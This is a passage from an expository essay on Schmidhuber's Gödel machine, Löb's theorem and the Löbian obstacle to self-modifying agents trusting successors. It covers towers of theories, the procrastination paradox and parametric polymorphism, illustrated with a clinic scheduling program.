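| Initial state | The scheduler's own code, symbol by symbol |
| Utility | The goal is the highest expected total of points |

The software therefore contains a complete description of itself. As with the successor that does the opposite, this is not circular, because a program can contain a routine that prints the whole program.

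The searcher tries out short programs called *proof techniques*, which write proofs. They can add a line to a proof only through a few built-in instructions, such as one that copies in an axiom and one that applies a rule of inference to earlier lines. As in LCF, they therefore cannot write an invalid proof.

Another instruction reads part of the machine's memory and adds its contents to the proof as a fact, labelled with the time. Schmidhuber includes it partly because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find its output. The scheduler could do a trial run of a new planner on one week and use the resulting timetable as a step in a more general proof about the planner.

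### The target theorem

The searcher has found what it needs when the last line of a proof has this form, which Schmidhuber calls a *target theorem*:

*u*[*s*(*t*₁) ⊕ (*switchbit*(*t*₁) = 1), *Env*(*t*₁)] > *u*[*s*(*t*₁) ⊕ (*switchbit*(*t*₁) = 0), *Env*(*t*₁)].

- *t*₁ is a moment slightly in the future, which gives the machine time to check the theorem and prepare to act.
- *s*(*t*₁) and *Env*(*t*₁) are the states of the machine and the world at that moment.
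- *switchbit* is a single bit of memory. If it is 1, the machine runs *switchprog*. If it is 0, the machine keeps its present code and goes on searching.
- ⊕ means "with this one alteration", so *s*(*t*₁) ⊕ (*switchbit*(*t*₁) = 1) is the machine's state at *t*₁ with the bit set to 1.
- *u* is the utility function, here the expected reward from *t*₁ onwards.

In words, running *switchprog* at *t*₁ has higher expected utility than continuing to search. A proof technique only has to show which utility is higher, not calculate either one. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's routines. It may be easy to prove that this change is worth the short time it takes, whatever the exact gain.

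### A rewrite of the scheduler's checker

Suppose the clinic rebuilds its scheduler as a Gödel machine. The planner and the checker, with its 200 trial weeks, together become the solver, and a proof searcher runs alongside it. Schmidhuber allows the solver to be a program that already modifies itself based on test results.

At present the checker has a new planner plan all 200 weeks before it looks at any of the timetables. The searcher considers a *switchprog* that would make the checker examine each timetable as soon as it is ready and stop at the first fault. A planner that fails in the fifth week would then cost five trial weeks instead of 200. The proof might run as follows:

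1. The axioms about the initial state give the text of the old checker, and the hardware axioms determine what it does.
2. Both checkers give the same verdict on every draft. The old one rejects a planner if any of the 200 timetables has a fault, and the new one stops early only when it has found such a fault.
3. The new checker never tries more weeks than the old one, and there is some chance that the planner will draft a faulty planner. The switch therefore lowers the expected cost of computing.
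4. The switch leaves the proof searcher as it was, so the scheduler can still find every later improvement that it would otherwise have found, and at least as soon.
5. The edit itself costs less than the expected saving.

Together these steps prove the target theorem for a suitable *t*₁. An instruction called *check* confirms that the last line of the proof has the right form and that *t*₁ has not yet passed. It then sets *switchbit* to 1, waits until *t*₁, and runs *switchprog*, which edits the checker. The machine has no other way to set the bit or start *switchprog*.

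Step 2 covers every possible planner in a few lines, whereas trials could compare the two checkers only on particular planners. Step 4 is harder to prove than it looks, because even a small edit changes the timing of everything that happens afterwards.

The draft that cut the trials to 20 weeks saves 180 trial weeks per draft, or three hours of computing with the one-minute planner, which is worth 0.03 points. But it accepts the planner that leaves gaps, which loses a point in every week with more than thirty nurses. If the clinic is likely to grow beyond thirty nurses and the axioms reflect this, the switch lowers expected utility, so no proof from true axioms can show that the switch raises it.

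### The argument against meta-levels

Designers of learning programs face a regress similar to the checkers' regress. One program learns a task, a second could improve the way it learns, a third could improve the second, and so on. Wherever the designers stop, the last program can't improve. Schmidhuber argues that a Gödel machine needs only one level. The proof searcher is part of *p*, so it can rewrite itself as well as the solver. The utility in the target theorem includes all future reward, so it already reflects how a change will affect later changes.

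The target theorem also guards against destructive later changes, although it seems to concern only the next one. Suppose a switch would install a careless proof searcher that would later ruin the solver. The lost reward lowers the left side of the inequality, so a valid proof from true axioms can't show that the switch is worthwhile. The machine can rule out the switch without simulating the careless searcher or any searcher that might follow it.

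The same reasoning protects the machine's goal. A Gödel machine can replace its utility function only if the replacement is better according to the present one. It can't adopt a bogus function that gives huge rewards for nothing unless doing so would score higher under the present function.

Schmidhuber's machine may even delete its proof searcher. He imagines a world in which the best possible life is to repeat one rewarding action as fast as possible. Proof search would only waste time there, so the machine could prove that it should delete the searcher. If an axiom about that world were false, the machine would have no way left to find a better program.

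The argument replaces the tower of checkers with a single proof, but that proof must establish much more, because it has to account for everything the successor might later do to itself. This is manageable for the checker that stops at the first fault, because the searcher stays the same. If the switch installs a new searcher, the proof must also show that the new searcher's decisions will be good.

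### Global optimality

According to Schmidhuber's *global optimality theorem*, if the axioms are consistent, any change the machine makes after proving a target theorem has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative later.

The proof is short. The machine can either switch now or keep searching. The expected utility of searching takes into account every better *switchprog* that the searcher might find later, as well as the utility lost while waiting for it. If waiting had higher expected utility, the target theorem would be false. So the machine doesn't take the first improvement over its present performance and risk missing a better one.

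"Globally optimal" therefore has a narrow meaning. The theorem compares a change only with what this particular searcher would find in the time available, so it doesn't show that the new program is the best possible one. Similarly, someone who accepts a job because it is better than continuing to look has considered the offers her own search would bring, but not jobs she would never have heard about. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* also calls Schmidhuber's criterion for switching underspecified.

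Schmidhuber offers a relaxed version that replaces > with ≥. The machine then makes any change it can prove does no harm, and the theorem guarantees only that switching is at least as good as waiting.

### Reliance on the axioms

The guarantee also requires the axioms to be true, not just consistent. Suppose the clinic has never had more than thirty nurses, and the programmer writes an axiom saying that it never will. The axiom is consistent with the rest of the theory, but the machine could use it to prove that the 20-week checker does no damage in weeks with more than thirty nurses, because the axiom rules out such weeks. The machine might then adopt the checker to save time. If the clinic later hired a thirty-first nurse, the proof would still be valid, but it would rest on a false axiom.

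Schmidhuber proposes stating uncertainty in the axioms. The programmer could give probabilities for different numbers of nurses, and the machine would then prove statements about expected reward. This is better than treating an uncertain number as known, but the probabilities are still assumptions, and the proof's conclusion can be wrong if they are.

The hardware axioms have the same weakness, since real computers make errors. Schmidhuber suggests that a realistic Gödel machine would treat every theorem as true only with some probability. This brings back part of the problem that made proof attractive, because if each check has its own small chance of a hardware error, the total risk grows with the number of changes. Repeating each check on several computers can make that risk much smaller.

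### Finding the proofs

Michael Zhang, a doctoral student at Toronto, comments that assuming a searcher that can work out the expected utility "almost feels like cheating". He argues that if a Gödel machine would solve the problem of building a general AI, then building the machine must be as hard as building the AI. Nearly all the difficulty is in the searcher, since the solver only gives the machine a starting point.

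Schmidhuber describes a searcher that gives each proof technique *w* a probability *P*(*w*), which is lower for longer techniques, and works in phases. In phase *i*, it runs every technique whose probability is at least 2<sup>−*i*</sup>, for up to 2<sup>*i*</sup>*P*(*w*) steps. Each phase gives more time to the techniques already tried and adds longer ones. If some technique *w* finds proofs in *f*(*k*) steps for problems of difficulty *k*, the whole search needs at most a constant times *f*(*k*)/*P*(*w*) steps. Since *P*(*w*) doesn't depend on *k*, Schmidhuber calls the search optimal up to a constant factor.

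The constant can be enormous. With 50 possible instructions, a technique 20 instructions long has a probability of 1 in 50<sup>20</sup>, or about 1 in 10<sup>34</sup>. The whole search may therefore take about 10<sup>34</sup> steps for each step the technique needs. At a billion billion steps a second, that is about 300 million years for each step of the technique.

Schmidhuber makes a similar complaint about designs by Marcus Hutter, another computer scientist. Their proof searchers are fixed and typically carry slowdowns of far more than 10<sup>1000</sup>. A Gödel machine can remove its own slowdown by rewriting its searcher, but the original, slow searcher has to find the first such rewrite. Schmidhuber ends the paper by asking which useful theorems a builder should add to the axioms so that the searcher doesn't have to prove them from scratch.

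Some rewrites may have short proofs. In one of his examples, a machine is at home at eight in the evening with an empty fridge, and the shops close at half past eight. It has no time to plan the best route, but it should be able to prove that leaving now is better than going hungry. He expects limited changes of this kind to be easier to justify than a complete rewrite.

If the searcher never finds a proof, the machine runs its original solver forever and uses part of its computing time on a search that achieves nothing. Schmidhuber thinks this shouldn't worry anyone, because if no proof exists then "humans cannot do much either". But people often make improvements that they can't prove. The clinic's programmer might adopt a planner after 3,000 faultless trials, with good reason, while a Gödel machine would need axioms that let it turn those trials into a proof about expected reward. The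 comparison with humans therefore supports only the weaker claim that nobody could do better *by proof*.

### Improvements that no fixed theory can prove

Moser and colleagues state precisely how proof-based checkers are incomplete. They use the same simple measure as before, where *J*(*p*) is 1 if program *p* outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. The checker accepts a successor *q* only if someone supplies a proof that *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*), written in a fixed theory that proves only truths. This checker is sound, but it misses infinitely many real improvements.

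A program could list every pair (*p*, *q*) that the checker can ever accept. It would go through all strings of symbols in order of length, test whether each is a valid proof, and write down the pair each valid proof is about.

No program can list every pair in which *q* really is better than *p*. Suppose one could, and let *q* be a program that outputs 1. The list would then contain (*p*, *q*) for every program *p* that never outputs 1. One could find out whether any program ever outputs 1 by running it while reading the list, since eventually either the program would output 1 or its pair would appear. This would solve the halting problem, because one can easily alter any program so that it outputs 1 whenever it stops.

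So the accepted pairs can't include every real improvement. Infinitely many must be missing, because if only finitely many were, a programmer could add them to the list by hand, and a complete list is impossible. A stronger theory would prove some of these but would still miss infinitely many.

Rewriting the proof searcher doesn't avoid this result. Schmidhuber suggests that a Gödel machine might replace its axioms with theorems derived from them, but that only shortens proofs. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* treats the searcher as part of the machine's changeable state, so a single fixed program can follow all its revisions. That program could also list every pair that the machine or any of its successors would accept, provided that they receive nothing from outside that a program couldn't compute. If every pair on the list is a real improvement, the list still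 omits infinitely many other real improvements.

How much this matters in practice depends on which improvements are missed. A theory at least as strong as Peano arithmetic can prove the result of any run that ends, because the steps can be written out as a proof. So with this measure, every missed improvement starts from a program that runs for ever, although the theory can't prove that it does. The clinic's scheduler has a weekly deadline, so it is not such a program.

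Schmidhuber makes a similar point about Rice's theorem, which concerns infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine meets only a limited number of events in its life. Many statements about such a machine can be proved in principle. But a proof that goes through all 10<sup>190</sup> possible weeks at the clinic would be as impractical as trying them. For such a machine, it matters more whether a short proof exists and whether the searcher will find it in time.

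### Attempts to build one

Nobody appears to have built a complete Gödel machine. In *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011) considered how to build one. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed Steunebrink, then a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, about the work.

Steunebrink had written a programming system, Sleight, in which running code can inspect and change its own instructions and working memory. Sleight divides its work into tiny blocks and can interrupt a program between any two blocks. On an ordinary desktop computer, this gave a program about 50 million chances a second to examine itself. A program can easily cripple itself but cannot crash the system underneath.

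Sleight also avoids a regress of interpreters. In some earlier languages, a program could change the interpreter that ran it, and that interpreter ran on another, in theory forming a tower with no top. Steunebrink objected that the meaning of such a system's instructions would be circular or have no foundation. Sleight instead uses one interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states, a design Steunebrink called a "reflective bungalow". To move up a level, it takes a state off the stack and continues from there.

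Steunebrink thought the problem of letting a program examine itself at any moment was solved. He was still trying to encode the exact rules by which Sleight runs its programs in a form that a program inside Sleight could reason about. It was also unclear how well existing theorem provers would work, because they are usually designed to reason about something that doesn't change, and here it would include the running prover. He was not optimistic that someone could program a Gödel machine, start it and simply wait. He was also working on systems that would grow under supervision, with occasional tests and corrections.

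Recent projects that use the name "Gödel machine" mostly no longer require proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on benchmark tests instead. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, require statistical evidence of improvement and limit the risk of error over the whole series of changes. A program might allow a 2.5 per cent risk of wrongly accepting the first change, 1.25 per cent for the second, and keep halving the risk, so that the total stays below 5 per cent however many changes follow. By the tenth change the allowed risk is about one in 20,000, so the program needs much stronger evidence and may reject more real improvements. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these guarantees are weaker than a proof's, and they tested the method on numerical and synthetic problems.

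*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* keeps the proofs. It adds axioms and a utility function to its own design for self-improvement and claims that Schmidhuber's optimality theorem then applies. Both additions are read-only, so the program cannot revise them, whereas a Gödel machine could. The result is mathematical, and the theorem still needs the same assumptions and hard proofs.

Steunebrink also mentioned a possible obstacle that faster computers and better theorem provers would not remove. To prove that a new proof searcher is worth installing, a Gödel machine needs reason to expect that the searcher's theorems will be true, and Löb's theorem limits its ability to prove that they will be.

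## Why can a prover not trust a successor that reasons as it does?

A consistent program that acts only on proofs can't prove in its own theory that it should adopt a successor just because the successor also acts only on proofs and follows the same rules. This is true even though the program already relies on those rules itself. It follows from a theorem about arithmetic that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

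### Löb's theorem

Let *T* be a formal theory that includes Peano arithmetic. *T* can express claims about its own proofs, because a proof is a finite list of statements, which a number can encode. Logicians write □φ (read "box φ") for the arithmetical statement that some number encodes a proof of φ in *T*. They write *T* ⊢ φ when *T* proves φ. □φ can appear as a line in one of *T*'s proofs, whereas *T* ⊢ φ is a fact about *T*.

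Löb's theorem is:

If *T* ⊢ □φ → φ, then *T* ⊢ φ.

The statement □φ → φ says that if *T* proves φ, then φ is true. Anyone who trusts *T* will accept this for every φ, but Löb's theorem shows that *T* can prove it only when *T* also proves φ itself. For instance, nobody has proved that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. If someone could show, within Peano arithmetic, that this claim is true if Peano arithmetic proves it, then Peano arithmetic would also prove the claim.

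The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts that Gödel constructed a sentence that amounts to "I am not provable", which is true but has no proof in Peano arithmetic. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether sentences that amount to "I am provable" are provable, and Löb answered him. If *H* is such a sentence, then *T* ⊢ □*H* → *H*, so by Löb's theorem *T* proves *H*.

### The derivation

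The proof uses three facts about □, known as the derivability conditions:

- **C1.** If *T* ⊢ *A*, then *T* ⊢ □*A*. A machine can check the proof of *A*, and *T* can reproduce the check.
- **C2.** *T* ⊢ □(*A* → *B*) → (□*A* → □*B*). A proof of *A* → *B* followed by a proof of *A* yields a proof of *B*.
- **C3.** *T* ⊢ □*A* → □□*A*. This is C1 again, but now as a statement that *T* itself proves.

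It also needs a self-referential sentence. Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program use its own text, and Gödel's diagonal lemma similarly lets a sentence of arithmetic refer to itself. The lemma gives a sentence ψ that *T* proves equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ".

Now assume that *T* ⊢ □φ → φ. Then *T* proves each of these lines:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | Diagonal lemma |
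| 2 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | Left-to-right half of line 1, with C1 |
| 3 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | Line 2, with C2 |
| 4 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | Line 3, with C2 |
| 5 | □ψ → □□ψ | C3 |
| 6 | □ψ → □φ | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □ψ → φ | Line 6 and the assumption |
| 8 | ψ | Line 7 and the right-to-left half of line 1 |
| 9 | □ψ | Line 8, with C1 |
| 10 | φ | Lines 7 and 9 |

The first six lines hold for any φ. Only line 7 uses the assumption, to turn "φ is provable" into "φ". Line 7 is equivalent to ψ, so *T* has now proved ψ. That makes ψ provable, and φ follows.

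### Why a theory cannot vouch for itself

The *reflection principle* for *T* is the claim that whatever *T* proves is true. Inside *T*, it becomes a separate statement □φ → φ for each sentence φ. If *T* proved all of these statements, then by Löb's theorem it would prove every sentence and so be inconsistent.

The single instance where φ is 0 = 1 is enough to cause the problem. Since 0 = 1 is false, □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 amounts to the claim that *T* never proves 0 = 1, which means that *T* is consistent. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove this only if it also proves 0 = 1. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

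Making the reflection principle an axiom doesn't help, because a theory whose axioms include its own reflection principle is inconsistent.

None of this is a reason to doubt *T*. Peano arithmetic doesn't prove that it is unsound, and nearly all mathematicians believe its theorems are true. Given a proof of φ, it can also prove that if φ is provable, then φ holds. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can trust itself about a statement only "when it already knows the answer".

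### The agents of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to self-modification in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport say that a property "tiles" if agents keep it over time. Here, the property is acting only on proofs.

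The agent has a goal *G*, such as faultless timetables for the clinic. It takes an action *b* only if it has a proof in *T* that *b* achieves *G*. Call the statement that *b* achieves *G* φ(*b*). The agent is considering a switch to a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. Switching is itself an action, so the agent needs a proof that it achieves *G*. The natural argument is:

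1. The successor will do *b* only if it has found a proof of φ(*b*) in *T*. The agent can establish this by reading the successor's code.
2. So if the successor does *b*, then □φ(*b*).
3. So if the successor does *b*, then φ(*b*).
4. So whatever the successor does will achieve *G*.

The argument fails at step 3, which infers "φ(*b*) is true" from "*T* proves φ(*b*)". The agent can't avoid this step by checking the successor's proof of φ(*b*), because the successor hasn't found that proof yet. Nor can the agent predict which action a cleverer program will choose in a situation that neither has encountered. It therefore needs □φ(*b*) → φ(*b*) for every *b* that the successor might consider. If *T* proved all of these, by Löb's theorem it would prove φ(*b*) for every such *b*. In the clinic's case, it would prove that every possible timetable is faultless, including one that leaves all the shifts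 empty.

This is the *Löbian obstacle*. In MIRI's interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), Fallenstein pointed out that the agent's designers do trust its theory, since otherwise they would have given it a different one. But the agent can't repeat the reasoning that justified building it.

An agent that refuses to change its code still faces the problem, because the agent that runs the same code tomorrow is also a successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* notes that an agent can't affirm the soundness of even its current reasoning.

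The Löbian obstacle applies even when the successor is an exact copy of the agent, whose code the agent knows completely. The agent's checker is sound, but so incomplete that it rejects the copy. This differs from Rice's theorem, which concerns methods for judging all programs.

Whether the obstacle arises depends on how the successor reaches its decisions. If the successor only ran the clinic's short fault-finding routine on each timetable, the agent could prove from the routine's code that every timetable the routine passes is faultless, without any reflection principle. The obstacle arises when the successor relies on proofs about things it can't test directly, such as the effects of a new planner over many years.

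### A weaker standard

It might seem too strict for an agent to demand a proof that its goal will be achieved, so *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) considers an agent that only has to do at least as well as a safe default.

Their agent has a fallback policy, which might be to do nothing, and an intelligent component called the suggester, which nobody fully trusts. The suggester proposes an action together with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof. If it is valid, the agent takes the action, and otherwise it uses the fallback. The agent can be uncertain about the world because expected utility is an average over possible outcomes.

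Suppose the agent considers a successor of the same design, and can prove that the successor's fallback is at least as good as its own. The successor will either use that fallback, which is acceptable, or take an action that it has proved to be at least as good. In the second case, the agent again has to infer that the successor's conclusion is true because the successor proved it. If both use the same theory, Löb's theorem applies as before. Assuming that such proofs are always correct would let the theory prove that *every* action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, which would make the fallback the worst policy possible.

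### A descending tower of theories

A theory can have a reflection principle for a weaker theory. Let *T*₀ be a theory that the designers trust, such as ZFC, the standard theory of sets. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus, for every φ, the axiom "if *T*₀ proves φ, then φ". *T*₂ adds the corresponding axioms about *T*₁, and so on. If *T*₀ proves only truths, then the axioms added in *T*₁ are true, so *T*₁ also proves only truths. The same reasoning applies at each later level.

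An agent that uses *T*₁ can carry out step 3 for a successor that uses *T*₀. It proves that the successor will act only if *T*₀ proves φ(*b*), and its extra axioms then give φ(*b*). Starting from *T*₃, a series of agents could run as follows:

| Agent | Its theory | Strongest successor it can approve in this way |
|---|---|---|
| First | *T*₃ | One that uses *T*₂ |
| Second | *T*₂ | One that uses *T*₁ |
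| Third | *T*₁ | One that uses *T*₀ |
| Fourth | *T*₀ | None |

The *n* + 1 theories from *T*₀ to *T*ₙ allow *n* successions, so four theories allow three. Fallenstein and Soares give the example of an agent that starts with *T*₇ and can rewrite itself seven times. The last agent can still act on its proofs, but it can't use this argument to approve another successor.

Starting with a stronger theory delays the end of the countdown but doesn't prevent it. The designers could start with *T*₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, or even with a theory *U* that contains the axioms of every level, so an agent using *U* could approve a successor at any level. But that successor has to use some particular level, and the countdown starts from there.

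Each successor can also prove less than the program that built it. For example, *T*₁ can prove that *T*₀ is consistent, but *T*₀ can't. This is a problem for a program that is supposed to improve itself. Fallenstein and Soares mention the tower mainly because it might suggest a better approach. Milawa's levels don't get weaker in this way, because Milawa only has to show that each new checker is faithful to Level 1.

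### How the obstacle compares with the regress of shadows

A shadow runs inside another program, which supplies its computing time and checks the result. The tower of theories is similar, since each theory endorses the proofs of the theory below it. In both cases, the lower level has to be smaller than the upper one. The shadow has to be abridged, so it leaves something out, and a theory endorsed in this way must prove less than the theory that endorses it.

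Nested simulation, however, is limited by computing time. If each simulated step takes two real ones, a computer twice as fast can handle roughly one more level of shadows. A faster computer doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle, because even an unlimited search would never find a proof of the reflection principle in a consistent theory. An agent that uses *T*₇ also doesn't have to examine the six agents that may follow its successor. It proves that whatever the successor does will achieve the goal, and this already covers switching to another program.

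The obstacle is closer to the regress of justification, in which each checker needs another to show that it is reliable. In both cases, a checker may be reliable before anyone has shown that it is. The fourth agent in the table would reject a successor that also uses *T*₀, even if that successor were excellent and everything it proved were true.

### Does the obstacle affect the Gödel machine?

A Gödel machine may install a new proof searcher only after proving that the new one is worth having. According to Fallenstein and Soares, it therefore meets the obstacle whenever it considers a successor that is another Gödel machine with the same theory. It can't prove that this theory is consistent, so it can't show that the successor's proofs will lead to good decisions. It could accept only successors with weaker theories, but then the theory would get weaker with each successor.

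They also found a less obvious difficulty. The machine has to prove that switching is better than carrying on as it is. If it carries on, it will still adopt whatever its theory proves to be worthwhile, but it can't prove that this theory is consistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so the searcher might happen to find a proof that exploits the contradiction and recommends the best possible program. Because the machine can't rule this out, it can't prove that any given switch is better than waiting. Schmidhuber's relaxed criterion, which accepts a switch that is at least as good as waiting, doesn't help, because the program found by chance could be better than the one it would switch to.

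The same difficulty affects the proof that the scheduler's checker should stop each trial at the first fault. One step counted it as an advantage that the scheduler would find later improvements at least as soon. But if the theory is inconsistent, some of those "improvements" may be harmful, and finding them sooner would be a disadvantage.

The scheduler could avoid this by leaving the timing of its proof search unchanged. Both futures would then contain the same later rewrites, good or bad, and would differ only in the cost of computing. Fallenstein and Soares's conclusion that the machine can't prove *any* action strictly better therefore seems slightly too broad. But the exception covers only changes that don't affect later decisions, which rules out a better proof searcher.

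Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem still guarantees that the changes a Gödel machine makes are good, provided its axioms are true. But the obstacle makes it doubtful that the machine will ever make the most important changes.

### Do real systems need to act on proofs?

The usual objection is that practical self-modifying programs don't rely on proofs. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code and searches for changes that improve its measured performance. The company presents this as a more feasible alternative to proving that changes are beneficial. Löb's theorem doesn't limit such a program, because the program never has to infer that a statement is true from the fact that it is provable.

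Fallenstein agreed in the MIRI interview that a realistic AI would not find proofs that its actions lead to good outcomes. She gave two reasons why work on the obstacle could matter anyway, though she hoped only that it would produce insights that might later be useful.

Similar self-referential arguments also cause trouble for simple kinds of probabilistic reasoning. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) extends the problem to logics of knowledge and belief, which many models of agents in game theory and computer science use. These logics have rules that match the three derivability conditions, and some also have the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, which has the form □φ → φ. These logics become inconsistent once the agent can form self-referential sentences. The problem therefore isn't limited to arithmetic, but it affects only reasoners that follow the rules exactly,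 which people and trained neural networks don't.

Fallenstein and Soares give an example that doesn't depend on formal proofs. An agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a good argument that the button will get pressed anyway. So it waits, and since its situation never changes, it waits forever. They call this the *procrastination paradox*, and report that it also arises in a system that uses probabilities to try to avoid the Löbian obstacle. The example shows that an agent can trust its later self too much, but not that an agent without proofs will be unable to trust a good successor.

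Fallenstein's other reason, which Yudkowsky and his co-authors had also stressed, was that a very long series of changes requires extreme confidence in each one. She added that no trial can show how an AI will behave once it is far more capable than anything its designers could simulate. She thought formally verified proofs were the only known way to reach such confidence. The proofs would describe the program on ideal hardware, and the AI would estimate the chance of hardware errors separately.

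Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, had suggested using a martingale instead, a statistical process in which failures can be correlated. This can limit the total risk over a very long series even if every step has some chance of failure. Fallenstein replied that it would allow slightly larger risks in some circumstances, but that most steps would still need extreme confidence. The gain can be much larger if failures cluster, for example when a few checkers are always wrong and the rest never are. But to benefit from this, the designers need good evidence that failures cluster this way.

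People are another apparent counterexample, since they change their minds and habits without proving anything. Luke Muehlhauser, who conducted the interview, answered that people barely modify themselves. He had gone from fundamentalist Christianity to a scientific worldview, but the basic learning processes in his brain had stayed the same. Fallenstein added that anyone who safely made a long series of deeper changes would probably have used computer-checked proofs. This is a conjecture, since nobody has made such changes by any method. MIRI also didn't claim that advanced AI would resemble a theorem prover. When the grant-maker Open Philanthropy wrote that MIRI expected robust reasoning to be "meaningfully analogous" to logic, MIRI replied that the analogy didn't need to be any closer than it is for humans.

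An agent could also settle for a high probability that its successor's conclusions are true, treating the successor's proofs as strong evidence rather than a guarantee. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, though he didn't show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. An agent of this kind also has to show that the small risks left by each change don't add up to a large one over a long series of changes.

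## Which ways round Löb's theorem have been found?

Every known way round Löb's theorem has a drawback. In a tower of theories, each successor reasons in a weaker theory than the program that built it, and the tower allows only a fixed number of changes. In their 2013 paper on tiling agents, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two constructions that avoid this limit. The mathematician Nik Weaver describes them in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* as endless lines of agents. Each agent can justify activating the next, and no agent's theory falls below a strength that the designer chooses at the start. Weaver adds that the constructions have "a nonstandard flavor". Both count down from a number that no agent in the line can identify.

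### A countdown with a hidden end

One theory *trusts* another if it proves, for every sentence φ, that φ is true if the other theory proves φ. The first construction is an endless list of theories *R*₀, *R*₁, *R*₂, …, each trusting the next.

One version uses ZFC. Let *C*(*n*) be the claim that no number up to *n* encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, then Peano arithmetic can confirm *C*(*n*) for any particular *n* by checking every number up to *n*. But it can't prove that *C*(*n*) holds for all *n*. The theory *R*ₙ consists of Peano arithmetic and, for every φ, the axiom

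*C*(*n*) → (if *R*ₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ).

Each *R*ₙ proves *C*(*n*), so each trusts the next. The definition of *R*₀ refers to *R*₁, whose definition refers to *R*₂, and so on without end, but the diagonal lemma makes such definitions possible.

The list is consistent if ZFC is. Suppose ZFC were inconsistent, and the first proof of a contradiction had the number *m*. Then *C*(*m*) would be false, the extra axioms of *R*ₘ would have no effect, and *R*ₘ would prove only truths. *R*ₘ₋₁ adds only trust in *R*ₘ, so it would also prove only truths, and so on back to *R*₀. ZFC can carry out this argument, so it proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, *R*₀ is consistent. If *R*₀ were in fact inconsistent, ZFC could prove that by checking the contradiction, and would therefore prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, this is possible only if ZFC is inconsistent.

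The list is therefore a tower whose lowest level is *m*. If ZFC is consistent, *m* does not exist, but none of the theories can prove that it doesn't.

### The procrastination paradox

*R*₀ is consistent, but some of its theorems are false. Suppose a line of agents faces the button from the procrastination paradox, which someone has to press at some time. Agent 0 uses *R*₀, agent 1 uses *R*₁, and so on. An agent leaves the button to its successor if it can prove that someone will then press it, and otherwise presses it. Agent 0 reasons as follows:

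1. Agent 1 will either press the button or leave it to agent 2.
2. Agent 1 will leave it only if *R*₁ proves that someone will then press it.
3. *R*₀ trusts *R*₁, so in that case someone will press it.
4. So someone will press the button whatever agent 1 does.

Agent 0 therefore leaves the button to agent 1. Agent 1 leaves it to agent 2 for the same reason, and so does every later agent with its successor, so nobody ever presses the button. *R*₀ proves that someone will press it at some step, but it can also prove for each particular step that nobody presses it then. Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong showed that every endless list of theories in which each fully trusts the next has this kind of fault.

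The single agent that Fallenstein and Soares describe makes the same mistake if it is allowed to assume that its later proofs are correct. Its fallback is to press the button, but it can prove that waiting is no worse.

An agent that reasons in ZFC can't make this assumption. It finds no proof that waiting is good enough, so it uses its fallback and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as how ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. Unlimited trust in successors can thus be as bad as no trust. A scheduler that trusts no successor never improves but still fills next week's shifts, while one with unlimited trust could leave an important job to its successors forever, each time with a proof that one of them will do it.

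### Trust in claims that fail at a definite time

Fallenstein and Soares also report an infinite sequence of *sound* theories, each of which trusts the next only about claims that something holds for every number ℓ, where a program can decide whether it holds for any particular ℓ. "For every ℓ, no shift is empty in week ℓ" has this form if a program can compute what happens in the clinic. "Someone presses the button at some time" does not, because no amount of waiting would prove it false.

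The earlier construction produces a list of this kind if the axiom added to *R*ₙ is only that *R*ₙ₊₁ is consistent if *C*(*n*) holds. Consistency is enough to make these claims true. Suppose *R*ₙ₊₁ proves that no shift is ever empty, but a shift will be empty in week 40. *R*ₙ₊₁ can also prove by calculation that a shift is empty in week 40, which contradicts its theorem. So if *R*ₙ₊₁ is consistent, its theorem is true. All these theories are consistent, by the same roundabout argument as before, so the added axioms are true and procrastination can't arise.

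This restricted trust also covers some goals about total reward. Suppose a faultless week is worth one point now and half as much for each week of delay. Everything after the first ten weeks is then worth at most 1/512 of a point. If a new plan is worse than the fallback, then after finitely many weeks the fallback's score so far will exceed the new plan's score so far plus the most it could still gain. Fallenstein and Soares use this to rewrite "at least as good as the fallback" in the required form. Discounting also removes the incentive to procrastinate, because a button pressed later is worth less.

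### Parametric polymorphism

In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other construction, *parametric polymorphism*, every successor can use the same theory. Programmers call code polymorphic if it works for many types of data. Here, one proof works for every value of an unknown number κ. The theory *T* consists of Peano arithmetic, with κ as an extra constant, and an axiom for each statement φ(κ):

If κ > 0 and *T* proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

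*T* may therefore rely on its own theorems, but only for a value of κ that is one lower.

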